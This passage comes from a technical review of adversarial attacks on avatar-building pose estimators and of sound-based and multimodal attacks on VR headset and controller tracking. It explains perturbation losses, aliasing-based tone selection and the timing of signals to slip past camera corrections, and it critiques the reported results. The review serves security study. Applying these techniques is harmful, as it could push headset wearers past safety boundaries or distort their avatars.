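The sum runs over pose, shape and expression. Because of the minus sign, lowering the loss during training increases the distance between the outputs. The attacker doesn't need the person's true pose. PGD starts from the generated noise because the distance and its gradient are both zero at the clean photograph.

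The loss has a weakness similar to the one Houdini was designed to avoid. Li and colleagues call the distance weighted, but the formula contains no weights, so an error in a fingertip's rotation counts as much as the same error at the shoulder, although it moves far less of the avatar.

Li and colleagues also tested the parts separately against SMPLer-X-H. The VAE alone raised the mean joint error by 3.8% and ControlNet alone by 10.5%. Together they raised it by 13.1%, and adding the adversarial loss brought the increase to 17.0%. PGD then added less than one percentage point.

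The text prompt contributed almost nothing to the attack, which raised the error across the whole mesh by 41.0% with the chosen prompt and 40.7% with no prompt. Three other prompts made the attack weaker. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the altered images often have visible artefacts, despite the request for invisible noise.

The method partly explains this. TBA's version of PGD limits the distance from the generators' noise rather than from the clean photograph, so the limit covers only what PGD adds. A separate penalty discourages large changes to the photograph but doesn't cap them. Li and colleagues also give two formulas for applying the noise. One adds it to the photograph, and the other averages the two, which would halve the photograph's contrast.

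### What the 41% rise measures

Li and colleagues tested TBA on two datasets. 3DPW contains videos of people moving indoors and outdoors, and UBody contains about a million images of upper bodies. On UBody they measured the mesh error, which is the average distance between estimated and true vertices. They also measured it after rotating and rescaling the estimated body to match the true one. All errors here are in millimetres, clean and then under attack:

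| Network | 3DPW, joint error | UBody, mesh error | UBody, mesh error after alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand4Whole | 100.65 → 113.96 (+13.2%) | 103.13 → 127.88 (+24.0%) | 43.16 → 51.25 (+18.7%) |
| OSX | 94.31 → 103.02 (+9.2%) | 86.37 → 89.93 (+4.1%) | 40.85 → 42.13 (+3.1%) |
| SMPLer-X-S | 82.67 → 104.48 (+26.4%) | 57.23 → 78.76 (+37.6%) | 32.28 → 39.84 (+23.4%) |
| SMPLer-X-B | 79.46 → 94.62 (+19.1%) | 50.75 → 70.22 (+38.4%) | 28.95 → 35.89 (+24.0%) |
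| SMPLer-X-L | 75.85 → 89.37 (+17.8%) | 43.26 → 58.29 (+34.7%) | 25.66 → 31.02 (+20.9%) |
| SMPLer-X-H | 75.01 → 88.43 (+17.9%) | 41.22 → 58.13 (+41.0%) | 24.64 → 30.00 (+21.8%) |

The maximum in the paper's abstract, 41.0%, is for the mesh error of SMPLer-X-H on UBody. Li and colleagues list it among their black-box results, but it is a white-box result because they made the noise with SMPLer-X-H's own gradients. They got a higher white-box result with SMPLer-X-L, whose mesh error rose by 52.9% when they made the noise with its gradients.

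The abstract's average of about 17.0% seems to cover only the SMPLer-X family. Li and colleagues report averages of 16.04% on 3DPW and 14.69% on UBody across all six networks. Success on the S, B and L versions is fairly weak evidence of transfer, because they share a design with the source network. OSX and Hand4Whole are better tests, and their results on UBody were quite different, with rises of 4.1% and 24.0%.

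TBA's advantage over simpler attacks is that it transfers better to other networks. In Li and colleagues' tests, a one-step FGSM attack using SMPLer-X-H's gradients raised that network's mesh error on UBody by 55.9%, more than TBA did. But the same FGSM images raised SMPLer-X-S's error by only 4.0%, compared with 37.6% for TBA. Some of this gap may come from differences in the amount of noise, since TBA's images have visible artefacts and the method doesn't limit both attacks to the same amount.

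The comparison with random noise has a similar problem. Li and colleagues write that random noise changed the error by no more than 1%, but in their own results the strongest of four noise levels raised the mesh error from 41.22 to 47.19 mm, a 14.5% increase and about a third of TBA's effect. TBA clearly raises the error more than the noise they tried, but they would need to test noise as strong as TBA's perturbation to show how much of the 41% increase comes from TBA's design.

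### LatentStealth and its three queries

LatentStealth, first presented as the Unnoticeable Black-box Attack, is meant to avoid visible noise. The attacker encodes the photograph with a publicly available VAE trained on ordinary images, adds a little random noise to the latent representation and decodes the result. Because the decoder produces natural-looking images, the changes tend to follow the photograph's textures and edges. The difference between the decoded image and the original becomes the first perturbation, $\delta$.

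The attacker then refines $\delta$ in pixel space. Each round sends the altered photograph to the estimator, reads the SMPL-X numbers that come back and computes a loss $L$ that balances the damage against the change to the image. The update is

$$\delta \leftarrow \delta - \zeta\,\nabla_\delta L$$

where $\zeta$ sets the size of the step. The standard attack allows three rounds, with one query each.

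On UBody, this raised the mesh error of SMPLer-X-H from 41.22 to 88.60 mm, or 115%. On 3DPW, the joint error of the same network rose from 75.01 to 103.45 mm, or 38%. The developers report average rises between 17.27% and 58.21%, depending on the network and dataset. The 58.21% figure is the average over eight measures for SMPLer-X-L on UBody. The 17.27% figure, from 3DPW, must be a mistake, because it is lower than the smallest single rise they report on that dataset, 17.92%.

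Most of the damage comes from the refinement. Latent noise without refinement raised the mesh error of SMPLer-X-H by 16%. Refining ordinary random noise in pixel space raised it by 54%, while the full method raised it by 115%. Making the latent noise five times stronger brought the increase only to 125%. Adding rounds had a much larger effect, with the error rising by 43% after one round and 292% after nine.

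The developers describe an attacker who can only query the estimator and has no access to its parameters. The update formula doesn't fit this description. By the chain rule, the part of the gradient that makes the pose wrong is

$$\left(\frac{\partial F}{\partial \delta}\right)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial L}{\partial F}$$

where $F$ stands for the estimator's output. The attacker can calculate the factor on the right from the 179 returned numbers. The factor on the left is how each of those numbers responds to each pixel value, and an estimator that returns only its answer doesn't provide this. The attacker could measure it one value at a time, as with the toy pinch detector, but a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 values, and each would need its own query. Random test directions would need fewer queries and give a rougher estimate. Three queries are far too few for a useful estimate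 either way.

Memory use also suggests that the experiments computed gradients inside the networks. The developers tried a variant that updates the noise in latent space, which also requires a gradient through the VAE's decoder. It needed about 44 GB of graphics memory, compared with about 7 GB for encoding and decoding without updates. Computing gradients requires storing a network's intermediate results, which would explain the difference.

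The results on Hand4Whole are puzzling, however, because FGSM and PGD changed its errors by less than 0.1%, as if no gradient from the network had reached the image, yet LatentStealth raised its mesh error by 37%. Part of LatentStealth's effect may therefore not depend on the target's gradients. Until someone repeats the attack on an estimator that exposes only its outputs, it is safest to treat most of these results as white-box attacks with very few steps.

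Another problem for an outsider is that the loss uses the person's true pose and shape, which dataset annotations provide but an ordinary photograph doesn't. The attacker could easily use the estimator's output on the clean photograph as the reference instead, as TBA does, which would require one more query.

The claim that the changes are unnoticeable is also hard to accept without a test on people. The loss penalises changes to the image, but the listed algorithm sets no hard limit on how much a pixel can change. Each extra round can add to the perturbation, so the largest errors may require more visible changes. A viewing test like the one by Shah and colleagues would be more convincing than an automatic image-quality score, especially if it covered three rounds and nine rounds separately.

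### Whether the avatar looks wrong

The 41% rise in SMPLer-X-H's error is large partly because the network is accurate to begin with. The increase is 16.9 mm. Hand4Whole's mesh error rose by 24.8 mm, but that is only 24% of its much larger clean error. Even under attack, SMPLer-X-H is more accurate on average than OSX and Hand4Whole are on clean images, on both datasets. If people find the avatars from those two networks acceptable, an average SMPLer-X-H avatar under TBA shouldn't look worse.

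Much of the increase in error also disappears once the estimated body is rotated and rescaled to match the true one. For SMPLer-X-H on UBody, the increase shrinks from 16.9 to 5.4 mm. This suggests that TBA often tilts, turns or resizes the whole figure and changes its posture less. The aligned error for the hand rises only from 8.47 to 9.09 mm, so the fingers hardly change relative to the hand.

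On the other hand, the rise in error can be smaller than the distance the avatar has moved. Suppose an estimator places a wrist 75 mm too far to the left, and an attack then moves the estimate 47 mm upwards. The new error is $\sqrt{75^2+47^2}\approx 88.5$ mm, a rise of less than 14 mm, although the avatar's wrist has moved 47 mm. If the attack had moved the wrist 47 mm to the right, the error would have fallen. This may be why FGSM made some hand estimates slightly more accurate in the tests by Li and colleagues.

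Averages can also hide a few severe failures. If one image in 20 gained 340 mm of error and the rest none, the average would rise by 17 mm, about as much as it did for SMPLer-X-H. Li and colleagues show examples in which the estimator fails to produce a plausible human figure, but we can't tell from examples how often this happens. In a video, onlookers may not notice a constant shift of 2 cm, but they would probably notice one that changed direction in every frame. The distance between the clean and attacked avatars in each frame would therefore be more informative than a percentage rise in error.

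LatentStealth has a stronger case. It raises SMPLer-X-H's joint error on 3DPW to 103 mm after three rounds, close to Hand4Whole's clean error of 101 mm, and to 177 mm after nine. An error of 177 mm would be obvious in most avatars.

### A wrong pose or a chosen one

Li and colleagues warn that attackers could make avatars act out harmful scenarios, and the LatentStealth paper mentions violent actions and racially offensive gestures. An attacker who wants to produce a particular gesture reliably needs a targeted attack, which aims at one chosen output, but TBA and LatentStealth are both untargeted. TBA's loss rewards distance from the clean pose in any direction, so raising an arm by 20° counts as much as lowering it by 20°. An offensive pose could appear by chance, but the attacker couldn't choose which pose or when.

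Many offensive gestures also depend on the fingers, which neither attack moves much. In tests on SMPLer-X-H, even nine rounds of LatentStealth raised the aligned hand error by only 2.5 mm, while straightening a curled finger moves its tip by several centimetres. A whole-arm gesture would be a more realistic goal because it would need only a few large rotations at the shoulder and elbow.

A targeted version is easy to write down. The attacker picks the SMPL-X numbers $p^*$ for the desired pose and minimises the distance to them:

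$$L_{\text{target}} = \|F(x+\delta)-p^*\|^2$$

Shah and colleagues ran the equivalent targeted attack on 2D joints. A pose estimator has no least likely pose to use as a difficult target, as a classifier has a least likely label, so they used real poses from other photographs in which no joint was close to its position in the attacked image. Many joints reached their targets, so someone with full access to an EHPS network could probably force at least a rough arm pose. Transferring this attack to another network would be harder than transferring an untargeted one, because the other network would have to make one particular mistake rather than any mistake.

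*SAGA* (2022) shows that a targeted attack can control a whole 3D surface, although its input is a mesh instead of a photograph. The attack slightly deforms the mesh of one person's face so that an autoencoder, which compresses the mesh and rebuilds it, outputs a mesh close to another person's face. With full access to the autoencoder, the attack took an average of 2.4 seconds per pair of faces. It could matter to a service that compresses scanned faces before storing or sending them. The paper doesn't show that an attacker could get the same result by altering a photograph, because the perturbation would first have to survive the conversion from image to mesh.

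### Photographs, webcams and headsets

These attacks apply most clearly to services that build an avatar from an uploaded photograph. The attacker needs to alter only one image and has time to compute the noise, and an error in the shape parameters remains until the user makes a new avatar. The attacker must alter the photograph before the service processes it, for example through a malicious photo editor. Users could notice visible artefacts in their own photographs, and the service may resize and compress the upload, which could remove some of the noise.

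People might also use such an attack to stop strangers from turning their photographs into avatars. They can alter an image before posting it, and would want the change to be invisible. TBA's average effects look too small to offer much protection.

In live streaming, a camera films a performer and software moves an avatar to match. The audience sees only the avatar, so an attacker has less need to hide the noise added to the camera image. Speed is the harder problem, as it is for live attacks on keypoints. An attacker who controls the video feed could instead replace the frames with a recording of another person making the desired gesture. This would let the attacker choose the avatar's pose, which TBA and LatentStealth can't do.

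An external camera that films a VR player from across the room raises the same issues. A headset on its own is different because its cameras never see the wearer's whole body from the outside. Its software usually reconstructs the body from the motion of the head and hands, so noise in a photograph can't affect the result.

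## False motion readings and head tracking

If a headset's estimate of its own position is wrong by half a metre, the whole virtual scene moves by half a metre, including the boundary that keeps the wearer away from the walls. An attacker can cause such an error by disturbing the headset's inertial measurement unit (IMU) with sound.

### How a sound becomes a false movement

The accelerometer in an IMU contains a tiny mass on springs. When the headset speeds up, the mass lags behind, and the chip measures how far it has shifted. Sound waves also shift the mass by shaking the chip, which produces a signal that looks like acceleration. Most sounds shift it too little to matter, but sound at the resonant frequency of the mass and springs pushes in time with their motion, so the movement builds up. The gyroscope, which measures rotation, also relies on a moving mass and has its own resonant frequency.

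Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Siren Song*, describe the reading $\hat s(t)$ as the true acceleration $s(t)$ plus a wave:

$$\hat s(t) = s(t) + A\cos(2\pi f t + \phi)$$

Here $A$ is the strength of the vibration, $f$ is its frequency, and $\phi$ is its phase, the point in its cycle where it starts. The IMU records the reading only at intervals, so it can record a fast vibration as a slow one. Without this effect, a fast vibration should do little harm, because it raises and lowers the reading equally often. Suppose the tone is 1,003 Hz and the IMU takes 100 readings a second. The tone completes 10.03 cycles between readings. The ten whole cycles return the mass to where it was, so only the extra 0.03 of a cycle shows up in the next reading. Over one second these extras add up to three cycles, so the recorded values are the same as those of a 3 Hz vibration.

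This effect is called aliasing. In general, a tone of frequency $f$ sampled $f_s$ times a second appears at

$$f_{\text{seen}} = |f - n f_s|$$

where $n$ is the whole number closest to $f/f_s$. At exactly 1,000 Hz, every reading would catch the mass at the same point in its swing, and the tone would look like a constant acceleration.

IMUs usually have a filter that removes fast vibrations before sampling, but a strong vibration near the filter's limit can get through. It can also overload the amplifier. If the amplifier clips one side of the wave more than the other, a constant offset remains in the signal.

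### From a false reading to a wrong position

Tracking software adds up acceleration to get speed, then adds up speed to get position. A constant acceleration error $a$, if uncorrected, therefore causes a position error of $\tfrac{1}{2}at^2$ after $t$ seconds. An error of 0.1 m/s², about 1% of gravity, puts the position off by 0.2 m after two seconds and 5 m after ten.

The frequency matters because the positive and negative halves of a wave partly cancel. A false acceleration that rises from zero as a sine wave with a peak of $a$ leaves an average false speed of $a/(2\pi f)$. With a peak of 0.1 m/s² at 3 Hz, the position drifts by about 1 cm in two seconds. At 1,003 Hz it would drift by only 0.03 mm, so aliasing makes the drift from the same vibration more than 300 times as large.

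A gyroscope error has a less direct effect. The accelerometer also registers gravity, and the software must know which way is down to subtract it. If the estimated orientation is wrong by 1°, about 0.17 m/s² of gravity remains and looks like sideways acceleration. If uncorrected, the error moves the estimated position by 0.34 m in two seconds.

The software corrects these errors using the camera images. It picks out distinctive points in the room, such as the corner of a table, and calculates how the headset must have moved for the points to shift as they did between frames. Many trackers also build a map of the points as they go, which is called simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM). At 30 frames a second, the tracker relies on the IMU alone for only a thirtieth of a second at a time. If the speed estimate is correct at the start of that interval, an acceleration error of 0.1 m/s²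 shifts the position estimate by less than 0.06 mm before the next frame. Trackers also estimate each sensor's constant offset and subtract it, which may cancel part of a steady false acceleration.

IMU faults can cause much larger tracking errors than camera faults. In *Understanding Sensor Vulnerabilities in Industrial XR Tracking*, Saha and Absur (2026) corrupted recorded sensor data before passing it to OpenVINS, an open-source visual-inertial tracker. Camera faults, such as missing frames and image noise, typically caused errors of a few centimetres. Some IMU faults caused errors of hundreds of metres, and the largest error was nearly 4,000 m. Saha and Absur simulated faults, not attacks, and a commercial headset would presumably restart its tracking long before the error reached kilometres. The effect of an attack therefore depends partly on how the tracker recovers from failure.

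### Misleading, snapback and drift

Huang and colleagues tested two open-source trackers, ORB-SLAM3 and OpenVINS. When ORB-SLAM3 loses track of its position, it starts a new map and resets its position to zero. OpenVINS continues from its wrong estimate without resetting.

The ORB-SLAM3 test used a recorded walk of about 4 m that lasted about ten seconds. In what the paper calls a "misleading" attack, a constant was added to the accelerometer readings and the images were left unchanged. Adding 2.1 m/s² caused an error of about 1.1 m in the final position, and adding 4.1 m/s² caused an error of about 1.8 m. Without the camera, 2.1 m/s² over ten seconds would cause an error of 105 m, so the images removed about 99% of that error.

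When the added acceleration exceeded about 6.1 m/s², the motion readings disagreed so strongly with the images that ORB-SLAM3 lost track and reset to its starting point, an effect called "snapback". This happened mainly when the disturbance began or ended. OpenVINS was more fragile in the tests. An added 1 m/s² shifted its estimated path, and 2 m/s² made its estimated position diverge without limit, which is called "drift away". A disturbance during only a tenth of a recording could cause this. The position looked normal during the attack, but the error grew exponentially after the disturbance ended.

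The direction of the error was hard to predict. In one test, a false acceleration along the forward-backward axis moved the estimated position up and down. So an attacker who wanted to shift a user's estimated position to the left would have to practise on the same tracker first.

Huang and colleagues also simulated a more realistic disturbance, based on readings from a HoloLens 2, Microsoft's AR headset, while a speaker played tones at it. This caused errors of up to 0.5 m, and snapback again occurred at an average shift of 6.1 m/s². But they took the range of average shifts partly from earlier research. On the HoloLens, the sound mostly made the readings more scattered and changed their average less, so the simulation doesn't show that sound can add a steady 6.1 m/s² to this headset's readings.

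### Four demonstrations on a HoloLens 2

Huang and colleagues produced snapback in physical tests. They put the headset on a remote-controlled toy car, drove it forward while a tone played, then stopped the car and the tone. The headset's estimated position jumped back to where it had started. They report success in more than 90% of attempts but don't say how many attempts they made.

A virtual sign placed 2 m ahead of the starting point should be 2 m behind a wearer who has walked 4 m forward. If the headset resets, the software places the wearer back at the starting point, and the sign appears 2 m ahead again. With repeated resets, the sign seems to follow the wearer around. While the sound played, objects sometimes also drifted by a few tens of centimetres without a full reset.

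Huang and colleagues built four apps to show what this could do:

- In a racing game steered by moving the headset, the virtual car kept returning to the start.
- A virtual keyboard drifted up out of view and came back, which would make typing difficult.
- A virtual wall that should have stayed behind as the headset passed it remained in front, hiding a notice board. An invisible version of the wall could block hand input instead.
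- A virtual bomb moved from one user's area into another user's private office, where the app's rules should have kept it out. In this case the attacker wears the headset.

They call the keyboard attack clickjacking, which usually means tricking someone into pressing a chosen button. The demonstration moved the keyboard but didn't measure whether anyone pressed a wrong key. No one had to wear the headset while the sound played, so these tests are good evidence about the display but little evidence of how people would react. The wall attack also needs an app that already contains a wall in a useful place.

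The attack had several limitations. It failed below a certain volume, and the tone that worked was audible, although it still worked when the same speaker played rock music over it. A tone aimed at the gyroscope had no visible effect on the real headset's display, and the Quest 3's motion readings showed no clear response to any tone. When the HoloLens was still, the sound didn't affect its position, perhaps because the software filtered out the vibration as noise. This is hard to reconcile with the keyboard demonstration, which the paper lists as an attack on a stationary user. Small head movements might explain the difference, but the paper didn't test this.

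Snapback also gives the attacker little control. It returns the headset to its starting coordinates, and the attacker can choose only roughly when that happens.

### Walking past the safety boundary

Jiang and colleagues used ultrasound and designed their signal around the gyroscope. A steady tone makes the estimated angle swing back and forth, which does little lasting harm. If the tone fades out slowly, the later, weaker swings don't fully cancel the first one, and an angle error remains. When the false rotation starts from zero as a sine wave with a peak of $c$, the remaining error is about

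$$\theta \approx \frac{c}{2\pi f_{\text{seen}}}$$

so a slower false vibration leaves a larger error. Their published version of this formula contains an integration mistake, but it gives an angle of the same size when the tone lasts a whole number of false cycles.

They tested the idea by adding false rotation to recorded flights and running three trackers on the result. ORB-SLAM's average position error rose from 0.149 to 0.404 m with a 5 Hz false vibration, but never exceeded 0.172 m at 20 Hz and above. VINS-Mono, another open-source tracker, was the most affected, and its error rose from 0.168 to as much as 0.831 m.

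The general pattern supports the theory, but the individual figures are doubtful. At 5 Hz, making the false rotation five times stronger reduced ORB-SLAM's error to 0.300 m. The third tracker, Kimera-VIO, was sometimes more accurate with the disturbance than without it, which suggests a lot of random variation between runs. The reported root mean squared error is often smaller than the mean absolute error. This is impossible for a single set of errors, so Jiang and colleagues must have mislabelled or miscalculated something.

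In physical tests, the sound made a Quest 2 on a mannequin's head register a slow backward movement. With the signal tuned for the best effect, the sound disturbed head tracking in 68 of 80 attempts (85%) across four headsets.

Jiang and colleagues then tested the attack on people walking. They marked out a safe zone 2.25 m long, with a strip of open floor beyond it to represent obstacles. The participants had to walk quickly to a virtual target near the end of the safe zone. During the attack, the virtual room and its safety boundary moved forward with them, so the headset gave no warning at the real edge. Over 15 walks, the participants went an average of 0.597 m past that edge. The attacker doesn't need to aim the speaker at the headset throughout the walk, because the position error remains after the sound stops.

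In a separate test of whether people would notice the room moving, Jiang and colleagues reduced the speed of virtual movement in software while ten volunteers with VR experience walked around. When virtual speed was 80% of real speed, only one volunteer had reported a problem. The researchers had asked them to report anything unusual and had given a wrong position in the virtual room as an example, so the volunteers were probably more alert than ordinary players.

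The two experiments give consistent results. At 80% speed, someone has to walk $2.25/0.8 \approx 2.81$ m to cover 2.25 m in the virtual room, an overshoot of about 0.56 m. This is close to the average overshoot of 0.597 m in the walking test.

But the software slowed the movement smoothly and in small steps, while a sound could produce a jerkier shift that is easier to notice. Only one of the ten people reported noticing, so the true share who would notice could be as high as about 45%. The conditions of the walking test also favoured the attack, since participants walked quickly in a straight line towards a target at the edge. Someone standing still would probably notice much sooner if the room began to slide. Jiang and colleagues compared the walks with the marked 2.25 m and don't report an average overshoot without the attack.

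Huang and colleagues' results conflict with those of Jiang and colleagues in several places. Jiang and colleagues disturbed a Quest 3 in 15 of 20 attempts, while Huang and colleagues found no clear response. The Quest 2 registered false movement on the mannequin's head, but the HoloLens did so only when it was moving. Differences in equipment may explain part of the conflict. Jiang and colleagues used an ultrasonic speaker with a separate amplifier. Huang and colleagues used a portable speaker and tested frequencies in fairly coarse steps, so they could have missed a narrow resonance. An independent test of both attacks on the same headsets would help settle the question. Jiang and colleagues also used ultrasound against hand controllers, which affects the avatar's arms instead of the wearer's position.

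### Disturbing the camera and the IMU together

In all these attacks, the camera images remain correct, which limits the damage. Chandio, Bashir and Anwar (2024), in *Stealthy and Practical Multi-modal Attacks on Mixed Reality Tracking*, try to remove this protection by changing the images and the motion readings consistently. Their example is a jogger who follows a virtual running partner. If the attacker drops some camera frames, the scene changes faster and the jogger seems to speed up. The attacker also changes the motion readings to match, so that the IMU data doesn't contradict the images. The app then tells the jogger to slow down.

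The attack waits until consecutive camera frames and consecutive sets of motion readings are both similar. It then alters a short run of both, because a missing frame is less noticeable when little is changing. The attack stops if the scene changes suddenly.

Chandio and colleagues tested this on about two and a half hours of data recorded with a HoloLens 2. They don't know how Microsoft's tracker works, so they trained SelectFusion, a neural network that combines images and motion readings and relies more on one when the other deteriorates. Changing both inputs together moved its estimate further than the sum of the shifts from changing each one alone. With runs of ten altered frames, the attack changed the jogger's speed by up to 0.3 m/s. A version that also rotated the path moved the estimated position by 32 m and the direction by 1.5 radians, or about 86°.

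These errors are much larger than those from sound alone, but the assumed attacker is also much more powerful. A malicious app on the headset has to intercept and change the camera frames while a nearby speaker precisely controls the IMU. Chandio and colleagues cite earlier work for both abilities but didn't demonstrate either themselves. The speaker's part is especially doubtful because their method involves doubling, halving or reversing the motion readings, and sound adds a wave to a reading rather than multiplying it. Doubling the readings would therefore require a sound that reproduced the wearer's own acceleration as it happened. When Huang and colleagues used real sound on the same model of headset, it caused a reset and some small drifts.

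The claim that the attack is stealthy also needs a better test. Chandio and colleagues test it by checking whether the similarity between consecutive frames stays normal, but they use the same measure to decide when to attack. When a fifth of the frame changes failed, the attack raised a speed of 2 m/s to 2.1 m/s instead of the intended 2.2 m/s. This is half the intended increase, although they describe it as most of the intended effect.

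An attacker who controls the computer that does the tracking doesn't need sound or altered images. Some research systems send sensor data to a nearby server, which periodically returns a pose, and the headset uses its IMU to track motion between updates. Saha, Absur and Debroy (2025), in *Detection and Recovery of Adversarial Slow-Pose Drift in Offloaded Visual-Inertial Odometry*, made such a server return slightly wrong poses to an emulated headset. Each wrong pose became the starting point for the next stretch of IMU tracking, so the errors carried forward. The average position error was 10 cm with a quarter of the poses altered and 14 cm with three-quarters altered. The average orientation errors were 16° and 49°, which a wearer would surely notice.

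### Attacks through the cameras, and what each attack is tuned to

There appears to be no published attack that misleads a commercial headset's head tracking through its cameras. The closest research concerns vehicles and robots. Nemcovsky (2022), in *Physical Passive Patch Adversarial Attacks on Visual Odometry Systems*, designed printed patches to mislead navigation software that estimates a camera's movement from pairs of images. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversary is on the Road*, attacked visual SLAM with a patch meant to go unnoticed. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on CNN-based SLAM Algorithms* (2025) tests attacks on a SLAM system that uses a neural network to pick out points in the image. On recorded data, altering the system's depth images had especially severe effects.

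A headset would be a harder target for a printed patch than a car with a single forward camera. Its cameras point in several directions, so a poster on one wall supplies only some of the points that the tracker follows. Any false motion from those points would conflict with the points in the rest of the room and with the IMU readings. A moving pattern projected across most of the room might work better, but this is speculation.

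The patches and the attack on the point-finding network are adversarial perturbations in the strict sense, because the attacker tunes them to make a particular model fail. The sound attacks are cruder. Huang and colleagues searched for a frequency that shook the accelerometer and then played it. Jiang and colleagues calculated the shape of their signal and tuned it on real devices, but they exploited the gyroscope's resonance and the way software adds up its readings, rather than a weakness in a learned model. The attack by Chandio and colleagues falls between these two kinds. They attacked a neural network, but they used the similarity of the input frames to time their changes, without using the network's gradients or searching over its outputs.

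A perturbation tuned to one network may stop working when the manufacturer replaces that network, but a software update can't remove a sensor's resonance, which depends on the hardware. Better filtering may reduce the effect. Jiang and colleagues tested two Quest 2 headsets with different versions of the system software. The sound disturbed head tracking in 19 of 20 attempts on the newer version and 18 of 20 on the older one.

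## Avatars driven by headset and controller motion

Hand controllers also contain IMUs, so sound can make a headset misjudge where the wearer's hand is. The avatar's hand then moves to the wrong place. Its elbow, shoulder and spine may move too, because the software infers their positions from those of the head and hands.

### From three tracked points to a whole body

AvatarJLM, the ByteDance network mentioned earlier, comes from Zheng, Su and colleagues (2023), in *Realistic Full-Body Tracking from Sparse Observations via Joint-Level Modeling*. It receives 54 numbers per frame. The head and each hand supply three for position, three for velocity, six for rotation and six for the rate of rotation. The output is the rotation of 22 joints in SMPL, the forerunner of SMPL-X. The network works as follows:

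1. A small network makes a rough guess at the whole pose.
2. The software calculates where this pose puts each joint, then replaces the guessed head and hands with the tracked ones.
3. A transformer, a type of network that learns how the parts of its input relate to each other, compares the joints within each frame, then compares each joint with itself over the last 41 frames. It does this six times.
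4. The final layers produce the joint rotations, and the software positions the body so that its head matches the tracked head.

A false hand position affects the rough estimate in step 1, replaces the network's estimate of the hand position in step 2, and affects the other joints in step 3. The network has learned from motion-capture recordings which arm and body positions usually go with a given hand position, so it produces a body pose that fits the false hand position.

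A false wrist position can change the angle of the avatar's elbow. If the wearer's upper arm is 30 cm long, the forearm is 25 cm long, and the wrist is 45 cm from the shoulder, the elbow angle must be about 109°. A false reading that puts the wrist 9 cm closer to the shoulder reduces the angle to about 81°, so the avatar's elbow bends by another 28° while the wearer's doesn't move. If the false position is more than 55 cm from the shoulder, the arm can't reach it, and the network would have to lean the torso towards it or leave the hand short of it.

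Training penalizes the network for any gap between the avatar's hands and their true positions, so the network learns to follow the tracked hands closely. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, this penalty reduced the average hand error from 3.1 to 1.6 cm, but it probably also makes the avatar follow a false hand position more closely.

An attacker can also exploit velocity. A hand that wobbles by 3 cm either way five times a second reaches nearly 1 m/s, so a small false vibration can look like vigorous movement. The network uses 41 frames at a time, so at 60 frames a second, a false reading can affect the pose for about 0.7 seconds after it ends.

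The avatar's pose is often wrong even without an attack. Zheng and colleagues measured a mean joint error of 5.2 cm for the upper body and 17.2 cm for the lower body on movements recorded with a PICO 4 headset and its controllers. They also found that the pose could collapse during rare movements, such as a fall. False hand motion unlike anything in the training data might have the same effect, though they didn't test this.

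### False motion in recordings and on real controllers

Jiang and colleagues tested AvatarJLM on 50 samples from AMASS, a large motion-capture collection. They added a sine wave to the right controller's data along two axes and found reconstruction errors in all 50. In the example they show, the avatar's hand sways from side to side. In a related test, a stronger wave caused larger changes in the angles of the hand, wrist and elbow, even though no sensor measures the elbow.

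The 100% figure is less impressive than it sounds because Jiang and colleagues don't state how large a change had to be to count as an error, and almost any change to the input of a network like this changes its output slightly. A figure in centimetres, next to the network's ordinary error, would be more useful. They describe the altered data as IMU data, but AvatarJLM receives positions, rotations and velocities that the headset has already calculated. The test therefore shows what happens once the hand position is wrong, but not whether a false IMU reading would make it wrong despite the camera's corrections.

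The researchers aimed ultrasound at the controllers of commercial headsets. It disturbed the avatar in 18 of 20 attempts on a Quest 2 with newer system software, 15 of 20 on a Quest 2 with older software, 20 of 20 on a PICO 4 Pro and 17 of 20 on a Quest 3, or 70 of 80 (87.5%) overall. They had tuned the signal for the best effect, and they don't give a minimum displacement for counting an attempt as a success. Meta's avatar software may work differently from AvatarJLM, so these results don't show how a particular network responds.

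The most specific physical result comes from a robot arm controlled by a volunteer wearing a PICO 4 Pro. The volunteer moved a controller quickly back and forth in a straight line, while a computer converted the controller's pose into the robot's coordinates, calculated the motor angles and made the arm follow. When the sound played, the arm swerved sideways. Jiang and colleagues ran 15 trials, counted all of them as successful and report an average displacement of 0.626 m at the arm's tip. With so few trials, the true success rate could still be as low as about 78%.

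This displacement was measured on a robot, not an avatar. The computer calculated the robot's motor angles directly from the controller's pose, so the robot could swerve without any error in a body-reconstruction network. Jiang and colleagues also don't say whether the robot moved the same distance as the controller or a scaled distance, and they give no average deviation for trials without sound. The result is good evidence that sound can seriously disrupt controller tracking, but weaker evidence of how far an avatar's hand would move.

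### Whether the false signal can hide from the camera

A displacement of 0.626 m is surprising because the headset's infrared camera also tracks the controller. According to Jiang and colleagues, the PICO 4 Pro combines the two sources with an error-state Kalman filter. As *Efficient Attitude Estimators* (2020) explains, this kind of filter keeps a main estimate and a separate estimate of its small error. For position along one axis, each camera update corrects the main estimate as follows:

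$$\hat x = x^- + K\,(y - x^-), \qquad K=\frac{P}{P+R}$$

Here $x^-$ is the position predicted from the IMU, and $y$ is the position the camera measures. The difference $y-x^-$ is called the innovation, and the gain $K$ sets how much of it the filter corrects. $P$ is the filter's estimate of the uncertainty in its prediction, and $R$ is the assumed uncertainty in the camera's measurement.

Jiang and colleagues explain the attack in two steps. First, the attacker chooses a tone that the IMU records as a wave with a whole number of cycles between camera updates, and times it so that the wave is at zero at each update. The camera updates then show almost no error. Second, after several such updates, the filter gives the camera less weight ($K$ falls), and the false IMU readings dominate its estimate.

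The second step doesn't describe a standard Kalman filter. After each update, $P$ shrinks to $(1-K)P$, then grows by a fixed amount $Q$ that represents the uncertainty added by the IMU. The measurement $y$ doesn't appear in this calculation, so good agreement with the camera can't lower the gain. If $Q=1$ and $R=4$, $K$ settles at 0.39 whatever the camera measures. Each update then removes 39% of a position error, so an error of 10 cm falls below 1 cm after five updates, or a sixth of a second at 30 updates a second. In a real tracker the gain also depends somewhat on the estimated orientation, but that doesn't make good agreement with the camera lower the gain.

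An adaptive filter could behave as they describe. The usual contrast, as *Adaptive Adjustment of Noise Covariance in Kalman Filter for Dynamic State Estimation* (2017) sets it out, is that a conventional filter keeps $Q$ and $R$ constant while an adaptive one recalculates them from recent data. A common method, given in *ProNet* (2022), reduces for one axis to

$$Q = K^2 C$$

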